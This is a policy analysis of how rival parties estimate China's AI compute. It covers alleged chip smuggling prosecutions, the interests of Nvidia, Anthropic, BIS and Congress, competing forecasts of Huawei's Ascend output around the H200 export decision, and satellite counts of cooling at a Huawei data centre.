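The methods were mostly commercial disguises. Janford Realtor posed as a property business, Dennis reports, and Hao Global labelled its chips as "adapter modules". In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN". In the case of the Supermicro servers, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up thousands of non-working copies in a warehouse to fool inspectors and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

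Not all of this is proven. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. The company is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

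Anthropic was therefore right about the scale and the use of front companies. Nvidia was also right to doubt that the baby bumps and lobsters had much to do with AI servers, and the cases do not show that it knew its reply was misleading. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal server exports. They included a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Even if that manager is guilty, the spokesperson who answered Anthropic in 2025 may not have known about the forgery.

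In the Supermicro case, too, an advocate of tougher enforcement can quote $2.5 billion and a sceptic $510 million. The larger figure is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025, though news reports often describe it as the amount diverted. The Justice Department's announcement gives no total for how much of this reached China, only the $510 million for a few weeks in spring 2025.

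$510 million would buy between 2% and 6% of the compute in ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling. Trade statistics cited by Nanos and colleagues imply a price of about $400,000 for an AI server. At that price and with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 10,200 chips. They would provide 10,200 H100e if they were all H100s or H200s, or 25,500 H100e if they were all B200s.

### AI labs and cloud companies

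Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would benefit if export controls raised their training costs. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) predicted that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher. American labs may also gain because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to other customers. The Trump administration recognised the concern about supply when it made adequate US supply a condition of H200 sales. But no public evidence shows that either benefit determined Anthropic's support for the controls.

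Anthropic's submission described Huawei's chips as weak and smuggling as serious, the combination that most helps a supporter of controls. It reported that Huawei's 910C delivered only 14% more arithmetic per watt than the Ascend 910 of 2019, and half as much as Nvidia's GB200. In Anthropic's own table, however, the 910C was 2.4 times as fast as the older Ascend, at 780 trillion operations per second against 320 trillion. Both comparisons are accurate, but measuring per watt makes Huawei's progress look much smaller. Anthropic acknowledged that the newest Chinese chips were "nominally competitive" on compute. Efficiency also matters to a data centre short of electricity, though Pottinger, who supports the controls too, lists power supply among the areas where China is doing well.

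Anthropic's view had not changed by December 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

Less is known about the cloud companies. The National reports that Microsoft, like Nvidia, spent early 2025 trying to persuade the Trump administration to overhaul its chip export policies. This shows an interest in looser rules, but not that Microsoft gave anyone a misleading figure for Chinese compute. Companies that rent chips to Chinese customers probably benefit from low estimates of remote access, because high ones make licensing requirements more likely.

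Reactions to the November 2026 rule showed how much money depends on such customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The rule exempts qualifying US-owned buyers, which gives American companies an advantage over foreign competitors. An American provider might therefore gain from a high estimate of how much compute its foreign competitors rent to China, as long as the estimate of its own rentals stayed low. No provider is known to have argued for such an estimate.

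### BIS

BIS has two documented interests that conflict. It needs to show Congress that it enforces the controls well, which is easier if little smuggling gets past it, but it also wants a larger budget, which is easier to justify if a lot of smuggling remains.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 both that the agency is succeeding and that it needs more money (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said it is fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" and that the penalties it imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also said its enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle, and asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of positions from 299 to 669.

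Both claims can be true, since an agency can improve and still be too small for its task. But the penalties are a poor measure of how many AI chips reach China. A rise could result from more violations, stricter enforcement or a few unusually large settlements. The three settlements Kessler named concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, and micro-electronics and automotive software. Only the Supermicro indictment involved advanced AI chips. The prepared testimony contains no estimate of smuggled chips, so Congress could not judge from it whether the new budget would be enough.

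Other BIS figures also suited its position, though that is not evidence that they were wrong. Its 2025 estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year helped it argue that the controls worked. Kessler's July 2026 description of H200 exports as "minimal" was reassuring to lawmakers who disliked the decision to allow them.

### The White House and Congress

Officials in the Trump administration have different interests in the numbers. The administration approved the H200 for China, so evidence that Huawei could supply Chinese customers anyway would help defend that decision. David Sacks's argument that the sale would take customers from Huawei is also strongest if Huawei is a serious competitor. Officials who want tighter controls, such as Rubio, have other priorities.

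In December 2025, as Trump was opening H200 sales to China, the Justice Department was prosecuting people for exporting the same chip, and it announced that Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty. CyberScoop reports that BIS investigators described the smuggled H100s and H200s as some of the most sensitive and controlled technology under US export law. Prosecutors and investigators have an incentive to stress how dangerous the chips are, and officials who defend licensed sales have one to stress how little China gains from them. The prosecutions and the licensed sales are legally consistent, because the law punishes exporting without a licence even if the government might have granted one.

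Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal in November 2026 and returned 11 days later at Trump's behest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had been responsible for following the export rules, and Senator John Kennedy called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about enforcement. This pressure on the administration gave the Commerce Department more reason to show that it had not missed much. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) called the controversy a pretext for controls that Washington already wanted. Global Times is a state newspaper with its own interest in the dispute, but American efforts to tighten the controls did begin long before the scandal.

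Members of Congress who want new legislation benefit from evidence of large-scale smuggling. On 17 November 2026, a news agency reported that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had accused China of using sophisticated smuggling networks and "industrial-scale fraud" to get advanced chip technology. The committee's report is titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must" (*US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, 2026). At about the same time, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said on television that Congress urgently needed to pass an export control bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *ICYMI*, 2026). It is undocumented whether this legislative aim affected the committee's findings, and someone who had found a serious smuggling problem would also want a new law.

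Congressional summaries of testimony need particularly careful reading because the politicians who conduct an interview also choose which parts to publicise. Two committees questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reported that Huang could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a customer it no longer supplies, or why the sales had stopped. Moolenaar called Huang "very naive" about China in a statement that evening, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committees planned to release the full transcript within days, which would make it harder to misrepresent Huang's answers, though they could still highlight the most embarrassing ones.

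### Think tanks and their funders

Think tank experts also tend to describe Huawei in ways that fit their advice. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that Huawei had made "enormous strides" and that scarcity would push China to invest more in its own chips. The article gave no estimate of Huawei's output and acknowledged that American chips were still better. Its argument depends only on the prediction that Huawei would grow faster without American competition, so it could be right even if Huawei's output in 2025 was small.

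Pottinger, who chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and was a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told Congress that China was falling further behind in computing power. He cited Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Measured in H100e, Nvidia's B200 is only about three times as fast as the 910C, so McGuire must have used another measure or compared different chips. Comparing individual chips also leaves out how many each side makes, although McGuire added that Huawei was failing to make up the difference by producing more chips.

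Pottinger's best evidence came from Chinese AI developers speaking at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, and Pottinger attributed those odds to the shortage of compute. The developers were not trying to help Americans defend the controls, though Chinese developers can gain from complaining about scarcity.

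Funding might explain why a think tank favours one side, but there is little public evidence to test this. Brookings' article carries a general notice that the institution has "a diverse array of funders" and that each publication represents only its authors' views, but the notice doesn't show whether a chip company paid for any of Brookings' work. To establish an interest, an analyst would need to know who gave money, when and for what. Even then, a donor may have chosen a think tank because they already agreed.

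### Sincere belief and inside knowledge

A party's position may follow from what it believes about the facts. Someone who thinks Huawei can soon replace Nvidia has good reason to oppose a ban, and someone who thinks it can't has good reason to support one. Both will cite figures that fit their position, even if neither has anything to gain. In its submission, Anthropic said its support for the controls came from its belief in scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve as developers use more compute. That belief and Anthropic's commercial interest would both lead it to support the controls, so readers can't tell from the submission alone which mattered more.

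While Huang was away from Nvidia, the company announced a halt to H200 shipments, although it still stood to earn money from them. This suggests that Nvidia's policy had depended partly on Huang's own views, but the evidence is weak because the company was also under much greater political pressure at the time.

Outsiders should be cautious about inferring motives from a figure, because even an executive's close colleagues can be unsure of his motives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a personal favour to someone. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

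Interested parties may also be the best informed. Nvidia has records of its direct customers and studies Huawei as a competitor, BIS sees licence applications and investigators' leads, and cloud companies know who rents their chips. SemiAnalysis uses money from selling its data to pay for collecting it. An analyst who rejected every source with something to gain would lose most of the people who have seen the evidence, but those people can choose which parts of it to share. Nvidia could count its sales to Megaspeed from its own records, even if Huang does not remember the number.

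## How did rival figures for Huawei's output enter the H200 decision?

In June 2025 a senior US official told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. In December the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, reportedly after officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026. Also in 2025, Nvidia gave the government a report that described Huawei as able to meet worldwide demand. Later counts show that Nvidia's estimate for 2025 was much closer to Huawei's actual shipments than the government's, and that the officials' forecast for 2026 was far too high. Nothing since has supported Nvidia's claim about worldwide demand.

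### From 200,000 to "a few million"

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first figure at a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), he said that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most of them within China. He was answering lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, but he also warned them against "a false sense of security", which suggests that reassuring them was not his only aim. The Wire China, a news magazine, attributes the same number to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testimony that June, but as a figure for all of China.

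In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, that the 200,000 figure was far too low. They forecast 805,000 Ascends for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, after 507,000 Ascends in 2024. They expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data, and they urged Washington to tighten the controls rather than concluding that they had failed. Their high figure for Huawei deserves some extra trust because they wanted stricter rules.

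Nvidia presented its report while it was lobbying for permission to sell more advanced chips in China. The Wire China, which reviewed the report in 2026, says Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. Nvidia expected SMIC, the Chinese contract manufacturer that makes chips for Huawei, to have produced more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with output reaching 50,000 a month. It also expected SMIC to be producing several million of the older 910Bs by 2027. Nvidia said SMIC's growth and Huawei's existing stockpile would give Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It did not say when Huawei's sales would rise sharply, or mention that its own chips are much faster.

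The report contained no new modelling of Huawei's output. Nvidia took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Reuters and Wall Street firms including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, so any agreement an official found between the report and those sources would not have been independent confirmation.

President Trump announced the H200 approval on 8 December. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump saw a lower security risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to China to flooding the market and overwhelming Huawei, and had paid particular attention to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. They had also concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware's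 *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* pointed out that Huawei was reportedly planning only 600,000.

These accounts show which estimates officials considered, but not how much the estimates influenced them. The account of the deliberations relies on an anonymous source, and the administration had other reasons to approve the sale. TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* reports that the administration attached a 25% fee to each shipment and that Trump said the exports would support American jobs.

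The origin of "a few million" is also unclear. Nvidia's forecast of 50,000 910Cs a month comes to 600,000 a year, the same as Huawei's reported plan. None of the forecasts that The Wire China describes was for millions of 910Cs in 2026.

### The objections in December

Representative John Moolenaar argued in a 12 December letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), that CloudMatrix beat Nvidia's comparable system only by using more than five times as many chips. He wrote that the decisive measure was a country's total compute, and that China remained far behind on it.

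Moolenaar also questioned whether the 910C was a Chinese achievement. The analysis firm TechInsights had found that the chip's critical parts came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. He thought it far from clear that China could make the 910C at scale without these suppliers, "or even at all". He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the H200 decision.

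Part of Moolenaar's case had a weak source. He cited an article on the financial site AInvest for the claim that Huawei's next chip would be a less capable model called the 910D, which he took as a tacit admission that Chinese factories could not match the 910C. Huawei's main new chip in 2026 was instead the 950, which is indeed slower than the 910C at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's full report on Huawei, from September 2026, Huawei shrank the chip's two pieces of silicon from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. This supports a milder version of Moolenaar's argument, since Huawei seems to have accepted a slower chip to suit SMIC's factories.

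McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, made a more detailed case for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He was defending chip controls he had helped design as a government official. He argued that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei's 2025 output would have only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He warned that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

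Huawei's output mattered to the H200 decision because it affects how much the sales would add to China's compute. If Huawei can supply every Chinese customer, an H200 sold in China mostly replaces a Huawei chip and adds little. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, the H200 adds to China's compute without taking business from Huawei. The officials' reasoning fits the first case, while Moolenaar and McGuire believed the second.

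### Dies, memory and finished chips

People can give very different figures for Huawei's output without anyone lying, because they may be counting different stages of the same supply chain. A factory first makes dies, the bare pieces of processed silicon, and then assembles them with memory into finished chips. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 finished chips for 2025, made up of 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, therefore corresponds to about 1.46 million dies:

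152,000 + 2 × 653,000 = 1,458,000

TSMC made many of those dies for Huawei shell companies despite US export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. TSMC maintains that it complied with the rules. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese company that had officially ordered the dies, and notified the authorities.

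About 3 million dies are enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's report described a stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips, and Moolenaar's letter also called the TSMC dies "chips". Anyone who took these chips to be finished 910Cs would have doubled the true number. Nvidia presented the stockpile as a source of strength, while Moolenaar saw it as proof that China could not make enough dies itself. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, agreed with Moolenaar on this point and asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if Chinese factories could produce so many.

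The TSMC dies are also a stock that Huawei can use only once. They could raise its sales in 2025 even if it could not keep selling at that rate.

Memory also limits output, because each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million foreign stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung alone had sent 7 million of them in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

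They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a limit. Their estimate for that year could therefore be 300,000 or more than 5 million, depending on whether it counted finished chips or the capacity to make dies. "A few million" lies between the two, so the officials may have used an estimate of die capacity that left out the memory limit. Their figure was never plausible as a forecast of finished chips, because even two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than all the foreign HBM that China had acquired and CXMT's expected 2026 output combined.

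A difference in scope might also explain Kessler's 200,000. Epoch AI's notes on its chip sales data suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. By that definition, 200,000 might even be too high, since Epoch AI judged in its September report that CXMT still made too little HBM at the start of 2026 to support hundreds of thousands of Ascends. But Bloomberg Law's account of the hearing mentions no such restriction, and a member of Congress who heard that Huawei could make 200,000 chips would naturally have taken this as its total output.

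### Why 384 chips can beat 72

The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs, spread over 16 racks, so closely that they can work as one system. Officials compared it with Nvidia's NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C's peak 16-bit speed as 752 trillion operations per second and the B200's as 2,250 trillion. Multiplying by the number of chips gives each system's speed in petaflops:

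CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.752 ≈ 289 petaflops

NVL72: 72 × 2.25 = 162 petaflops

Huawei's system is about 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's rack on paper. Each Huawei chip is a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the system has over five times as many. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that it uses nearly four times as much power. According to Epoch AI, each Huawei chip can send data to the others at 400 gigabytes per second, less than half the rate in Nvidia's rack. The extra power matters less in China than elsewhere. Moolenaar quoted SemiAnalysis's view that China is short of silicon, not electricity.

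The officials were therefore right that Huawei had a system to match Nvidia's, at least in peak arithmetic. But the comparison leaves out how many systems each company can build. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 910Cs in 2025, enough for about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems if it had used every chip for them. Nvidia made about 3.6 million Blackwells that year on McGuire's assumptions, enough for 50,000 NVL72 racks. Each CloudMatrix is 1.8 times as fast as a rack, so Huawei's 1,560 systems would equal about 2,800 racks, less than 6% of Nvidia's 50,000.

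McGuire made a similar comparison up to 2027. Even if Huawei produced far more chips than he expected, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its larger SuperPods, each with 8,192 chips. He expected Nvidia to make almost 300,000 comparable racks over the same period.

### How McGuire reached 5%

For his generous case, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 910Cs in 2025. For Nvidia he used 4.5 million chips, the middle of a range that Jensen Huang had given. He took 80% of them to be Blackwells and 20% to be chips of the older Hopper generation. The calculation is easy to repeat with the speeds that Blablová and Rahman list, using the B200 for all the Blackwells and the H100 for all the Hoppers. In millions of petaflops:

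Huawei: 0.8 × 0.752 = 0.60

Nvidia: 3.6 × 2.25 + 0.9 × 0.989 = 8.99

0.60 / 8.99 ≈ 6.7%

McGuire's own result was 5.3%, according to The Wire China. That figure requires counting an average Blackwell as about 3.9 910Cs, but a B200 counts as only 3. McGuire rated Nvidia's best chips at about five times Huawei's best, so a mixture of B200s and newer B300s would produce his result. The B300 is only 3.3 times as fast as the 910C at 16-bit precision, so the fivefold ratio makes sense only if McGuire gave the B300 credit for its fast 4-bit mode, which the 910C lacks. The choice of precision changes Huawei's share by a percentage point or two, far too little to make the two companies' outputs comparable.

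The calculation also leaves out other chipmakers. McGuire estimated that Google's AI chips for 2025 had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that 300,000 chips from the Chinese company Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's total. Including Google and Cambricon would reduce the Chinese share slightly. But he did not count Alibaba's T-Head or Baidu's Kunlunxin, which together shipped more than three times as many chips as Cambricon in 2025.

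McGuire made one significant mistake about Huawei's output. He described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published a forecast of 805,000 three months earlier. He also cited SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage, but its September article gave a figure of that size for 2026. His main estimate for 2025, 400,000 910Cs, was therefore too low, and the case he presented as very aggressive was close to what happened.

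His conclusion still holds despite the mistake, because he had also calculated the higher case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 Ascend chips provided 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. This is slightly less than 800,000 910Cs would have provided, because about a quarter of the chips were 910Bs. With Nvidia's output calculated as above, Huawei's share is 5.8%.

### Which forecast for 2025 was nearest?

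The best published count comes from the market research firm IDC. Reuters obtained IDC's figures in spring 2026, and Khaleej Times carried the story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

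A company report offers a partial check on IDC's accuracy. Shanghai-listed Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips of all types in 2025, and IDC's figure for Cambricon is 116,000. The close match supports IDC's accuracy, unless IDC took its number from Cambricon. Huawei publishes no such count, so the same check isn't possible for Huawei.

IDC's Huawei figure may also include less powerful chips, as its Nvidia figure probably does. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025, but ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese customers bought fewer than 1.5 million H20s in more than a year of sales, and smuggled chips would not easily make up the difference.

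Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, is almost the same as IDC's. But it does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's forecast, because Epoch AI relied heavily on SemiAnalysis for the number of 910Cs. The table therefore uses IDC's count to score the forecasts.

| Forecast for 2025 | Number of Huawei chips | Compared with IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June | 200,000 | 75% too low |
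| Huawei's reported target, cited by Blablová and Rahman in July | 400,000 | 51% too low |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 14% too low |
| Mizuho | more than 700,000 | up to 14% too low |
| SemiAnalysis, September | 805,000 | 1% too low |
| Nvidia's report | 1 million | 23% too high |

SemiAnalysis's estimate of finished chips was the closest, though it was made when two thirds of the year had passed. An earlier forecast by the bank Mizuho was also fairly accurate. According to Wccftech's *Mizuho*, the bank expected more than 700,000 Ascends even though it thought only about 30% of the dies SMIC made for them worked. Stockpiled TSMC dies help explain how Huawei could sell so many chips with so few working dies from SMIC.

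Nvidia's forecast was too high, but it was far more accurate than Kessler's. Officials who relied on the Commerce Department's figure would have underestimated Huawei's shipments by a factor of four. If Lutnick really gave 200,000 as the total for all of China, that was too low by a factor of eight, since IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards. Kessler's number might be the most accurate in the table under the narrow definition Epoch AI suggested, which covers only Ascends made entirely in China, but nobody has published a count of those.

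Nvidia's range for 2024 was also reasonable. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output that year at about 450,000, the top of Nvidia's range. The bottom of the range, 200,000, matches a Financial Times figure that Epoch AI treats as an outlier.

### The forecasts for 2026

No full count for 2026 exists yet. In its September report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascends during the year, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship that many. Only about 430,000 would be 910Cs, and another 320,000 would be 950DTs, which also use HBM. The remaining 750,000 would be 950PRs, for which Huawei appears to have avoided the HBM shortage by using slower but more plentiful memory.

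The estimate for the 910C depends on how much foreign HBM Huawei had left. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had received 80% of China's 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It had already used about 7.6 million, allowing for chips that failed in assembly. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, at eight per chip and with one chip in five failing, would yield:

2,800,000 / 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

Epoch AI added another 150,000 chips because it thought Huawei had also smuggled in HBM during 2025, which would have made Huawei's stockpile last longer. Epoch called its smuggling estimate highly speculative. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks instead of 80% of them, the stockpile alone would have been enough for about 540,000 910Cs.

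| Forecast for 2026 | Number | Epoch AI's later estimate for the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, December 2025 | "a few million" 910Cs | 430,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan | 600,000 910Cs | 430,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025, assuming no smuggling | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 430,000 |
| McGuire's main case | 1 million Ascends | 1.5 million |
| McGuire's generous case | 2 million Ascends | 1.5 million |

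The officials' forecast was the furthest off. Even if "a few million" meant only two million, the lowest reasonable reading, they overestimated 910C production almost fivefold. The forecast would still be wrong as a count of all Ascend chips, but it would be about right as a count of dies, because the 910C and 950 each use two and 1.5 million chips would therefore contain 3 million. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* shows how easily chips and dies could be confused, since Huawei's reported plan for 2026 included both 600,000 finished 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models.

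Two million would also have been more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 600,000 910Cs for 2025. Epoch AI expected the foreign memory that this output depended on to run out during 2026.

Nvidia's forecast that SMIC will produce several million 910Bs in 2027 is also unlikely, because Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes none.

SemiAnalysis, the most accurate forecaster for 2025, underestimated Huawei's output for 2026. It predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips than in 2025 if no HBM was smuggled in, but production has probably nearly doubled. The firm had expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and its forecast did not account for a chip like the 950PR that did not need HBM.

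McGuire's two cases fall on either side of Epoch AI's estimate. *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, from the research firm DIGITIMES, forecast that Huawei would supply more than half of 2.12 million high-end Chinese accelerators, which is close to his main case. But DIGITIMES may define high-end accelerators more narrowly than others do. The growth rate it gives implies that all Chinese companies shipped about 900,000 such chips in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count.

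McGuire misjudged Beijing's attitude to American chips. He thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to negotiate for something better. China got permission to buy the H200, but in November 2026 it was still withholding import approval for hundreds of thousands of them. His scenario of 3 million H200s reaching China in 2026 did not happen either, so there has been no real test of whether large H200 sales would have added to China's compute or mainly taken customers from Huawei.

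### World demand, and the replies

Nvidia's boldest statement was that Huawei had the flexibility to satisfy global demand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell compute equal to about 23 million H100s in 2026. To match that, Huawei would have to make about 30 million 910Cs. The TSMC stockpile was enough for 1.5 million at most, or about 5% of that number. Even 3 million 910Cs, one reading of the officials' forecast, would have provided only a tenth of Nvidia's compute.

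Huawei's actual position in 2026 is weaker still. Somala and Bye estimate that it will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand.

Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers and had damaged its credibility in Congress. Heim said there were good arguments against export controls, but that Nvidia was using technical terms to confuse people instead of making them. Allen supports the controls, so his criticism is not neutral, but Heim's point stands. Nvidia could have used its fairly accurate count to argue that shutting the company out of China would help a growing competitor, without claiming that this competitor could supply the world.

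An Nvidia spokesperson declined to comment on the report but told The Wire China that Chinese companies' ability to produce competitive AI systems was "a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. These remarks were about the quality of Chinese systems rather than the number of chips Huawei can make. The spokesperson added that Nvidia puts national security ahead of commercial opportunity when the two conflict. Huawei and SMIC did not respond to the magazine.

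The White House did not defend the production estimate in its public reply. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, told Bloomberg that the administration was committed to the dominance of American technology "without compromising on national security". David Sacks had given a fuller reason, that the sale would take customers from Huawei. But Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that within days of the announcement he was no longer sure this would work. He doubted whether Beijing would let the chips in, not how many chips Huawei could make.

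## Which evidence does not depend on the parties' word?

Some evidence about Chinese compute comes from things that no interested party fully controls, such as the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof or two countries' records of the same trade. None of it measures compute directly, so analysts need other figures to convert megawatts or dollars into chip counts, and some of those figures come from Huawei, anonymous sources or prosecutors.

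### Counting cooling units from space

Nearly all the electricity an AI server uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much hardware it can hold. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution satellite images to date the construction of data centres, then much sharper ones, ideally with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, to identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units and their fans.

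Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia:

1. They looked for buildings with enough cooling for AI servers, which tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. This ruled out the campus's northern zone and left four apparently complete buildings.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
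3. They looked for signs of use. Vapour hung over a cooling tower in one image, and fans in another had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Three buildings were running by August 2026, and they expected the fourth to start by December.
4. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with chips it had sold four months earlier. For the three running buildings, this gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.
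5. They converted the chips at Huawei's rated speeds and got 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

To get from megawatts to chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a directory of data centres, also multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. This reduces the four buildings' 286 megawatts to about 217, of which the three running buildings account for 170.

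The images are strong evidence that the buildings exist and that three of them are operating. The number of chips is less certain. Cooling fans can run at different speeds, so a unit's real capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The occupancy figure covers the whole zone, and if Huawei's own racks were all full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e. If the 910C delivered only 60% of an H100's performance, an unconfirmed figure attributed to DeepSeek, the estimate would fall to about 66,000. Both results are within the published range.

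Cottier and Bye considered their result plausible because Horinger would hold about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That share does not confirm the sales total, because they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings. It is also impossible to tell from above whether a server contains Ascends or smuggled Nvidia chips.

Satellite images are most useful for testing large claims about a particular place. One report suggested that the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings, but in August 2026 Epoch AI could see only one new building under construction. That building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, and Epoch does not expect it to open until early 2028. Even allowing for uncertainty, Horinger has far less compute than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated compute, or about eight times if Horinger's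 true figure is at the top of its estimated range.

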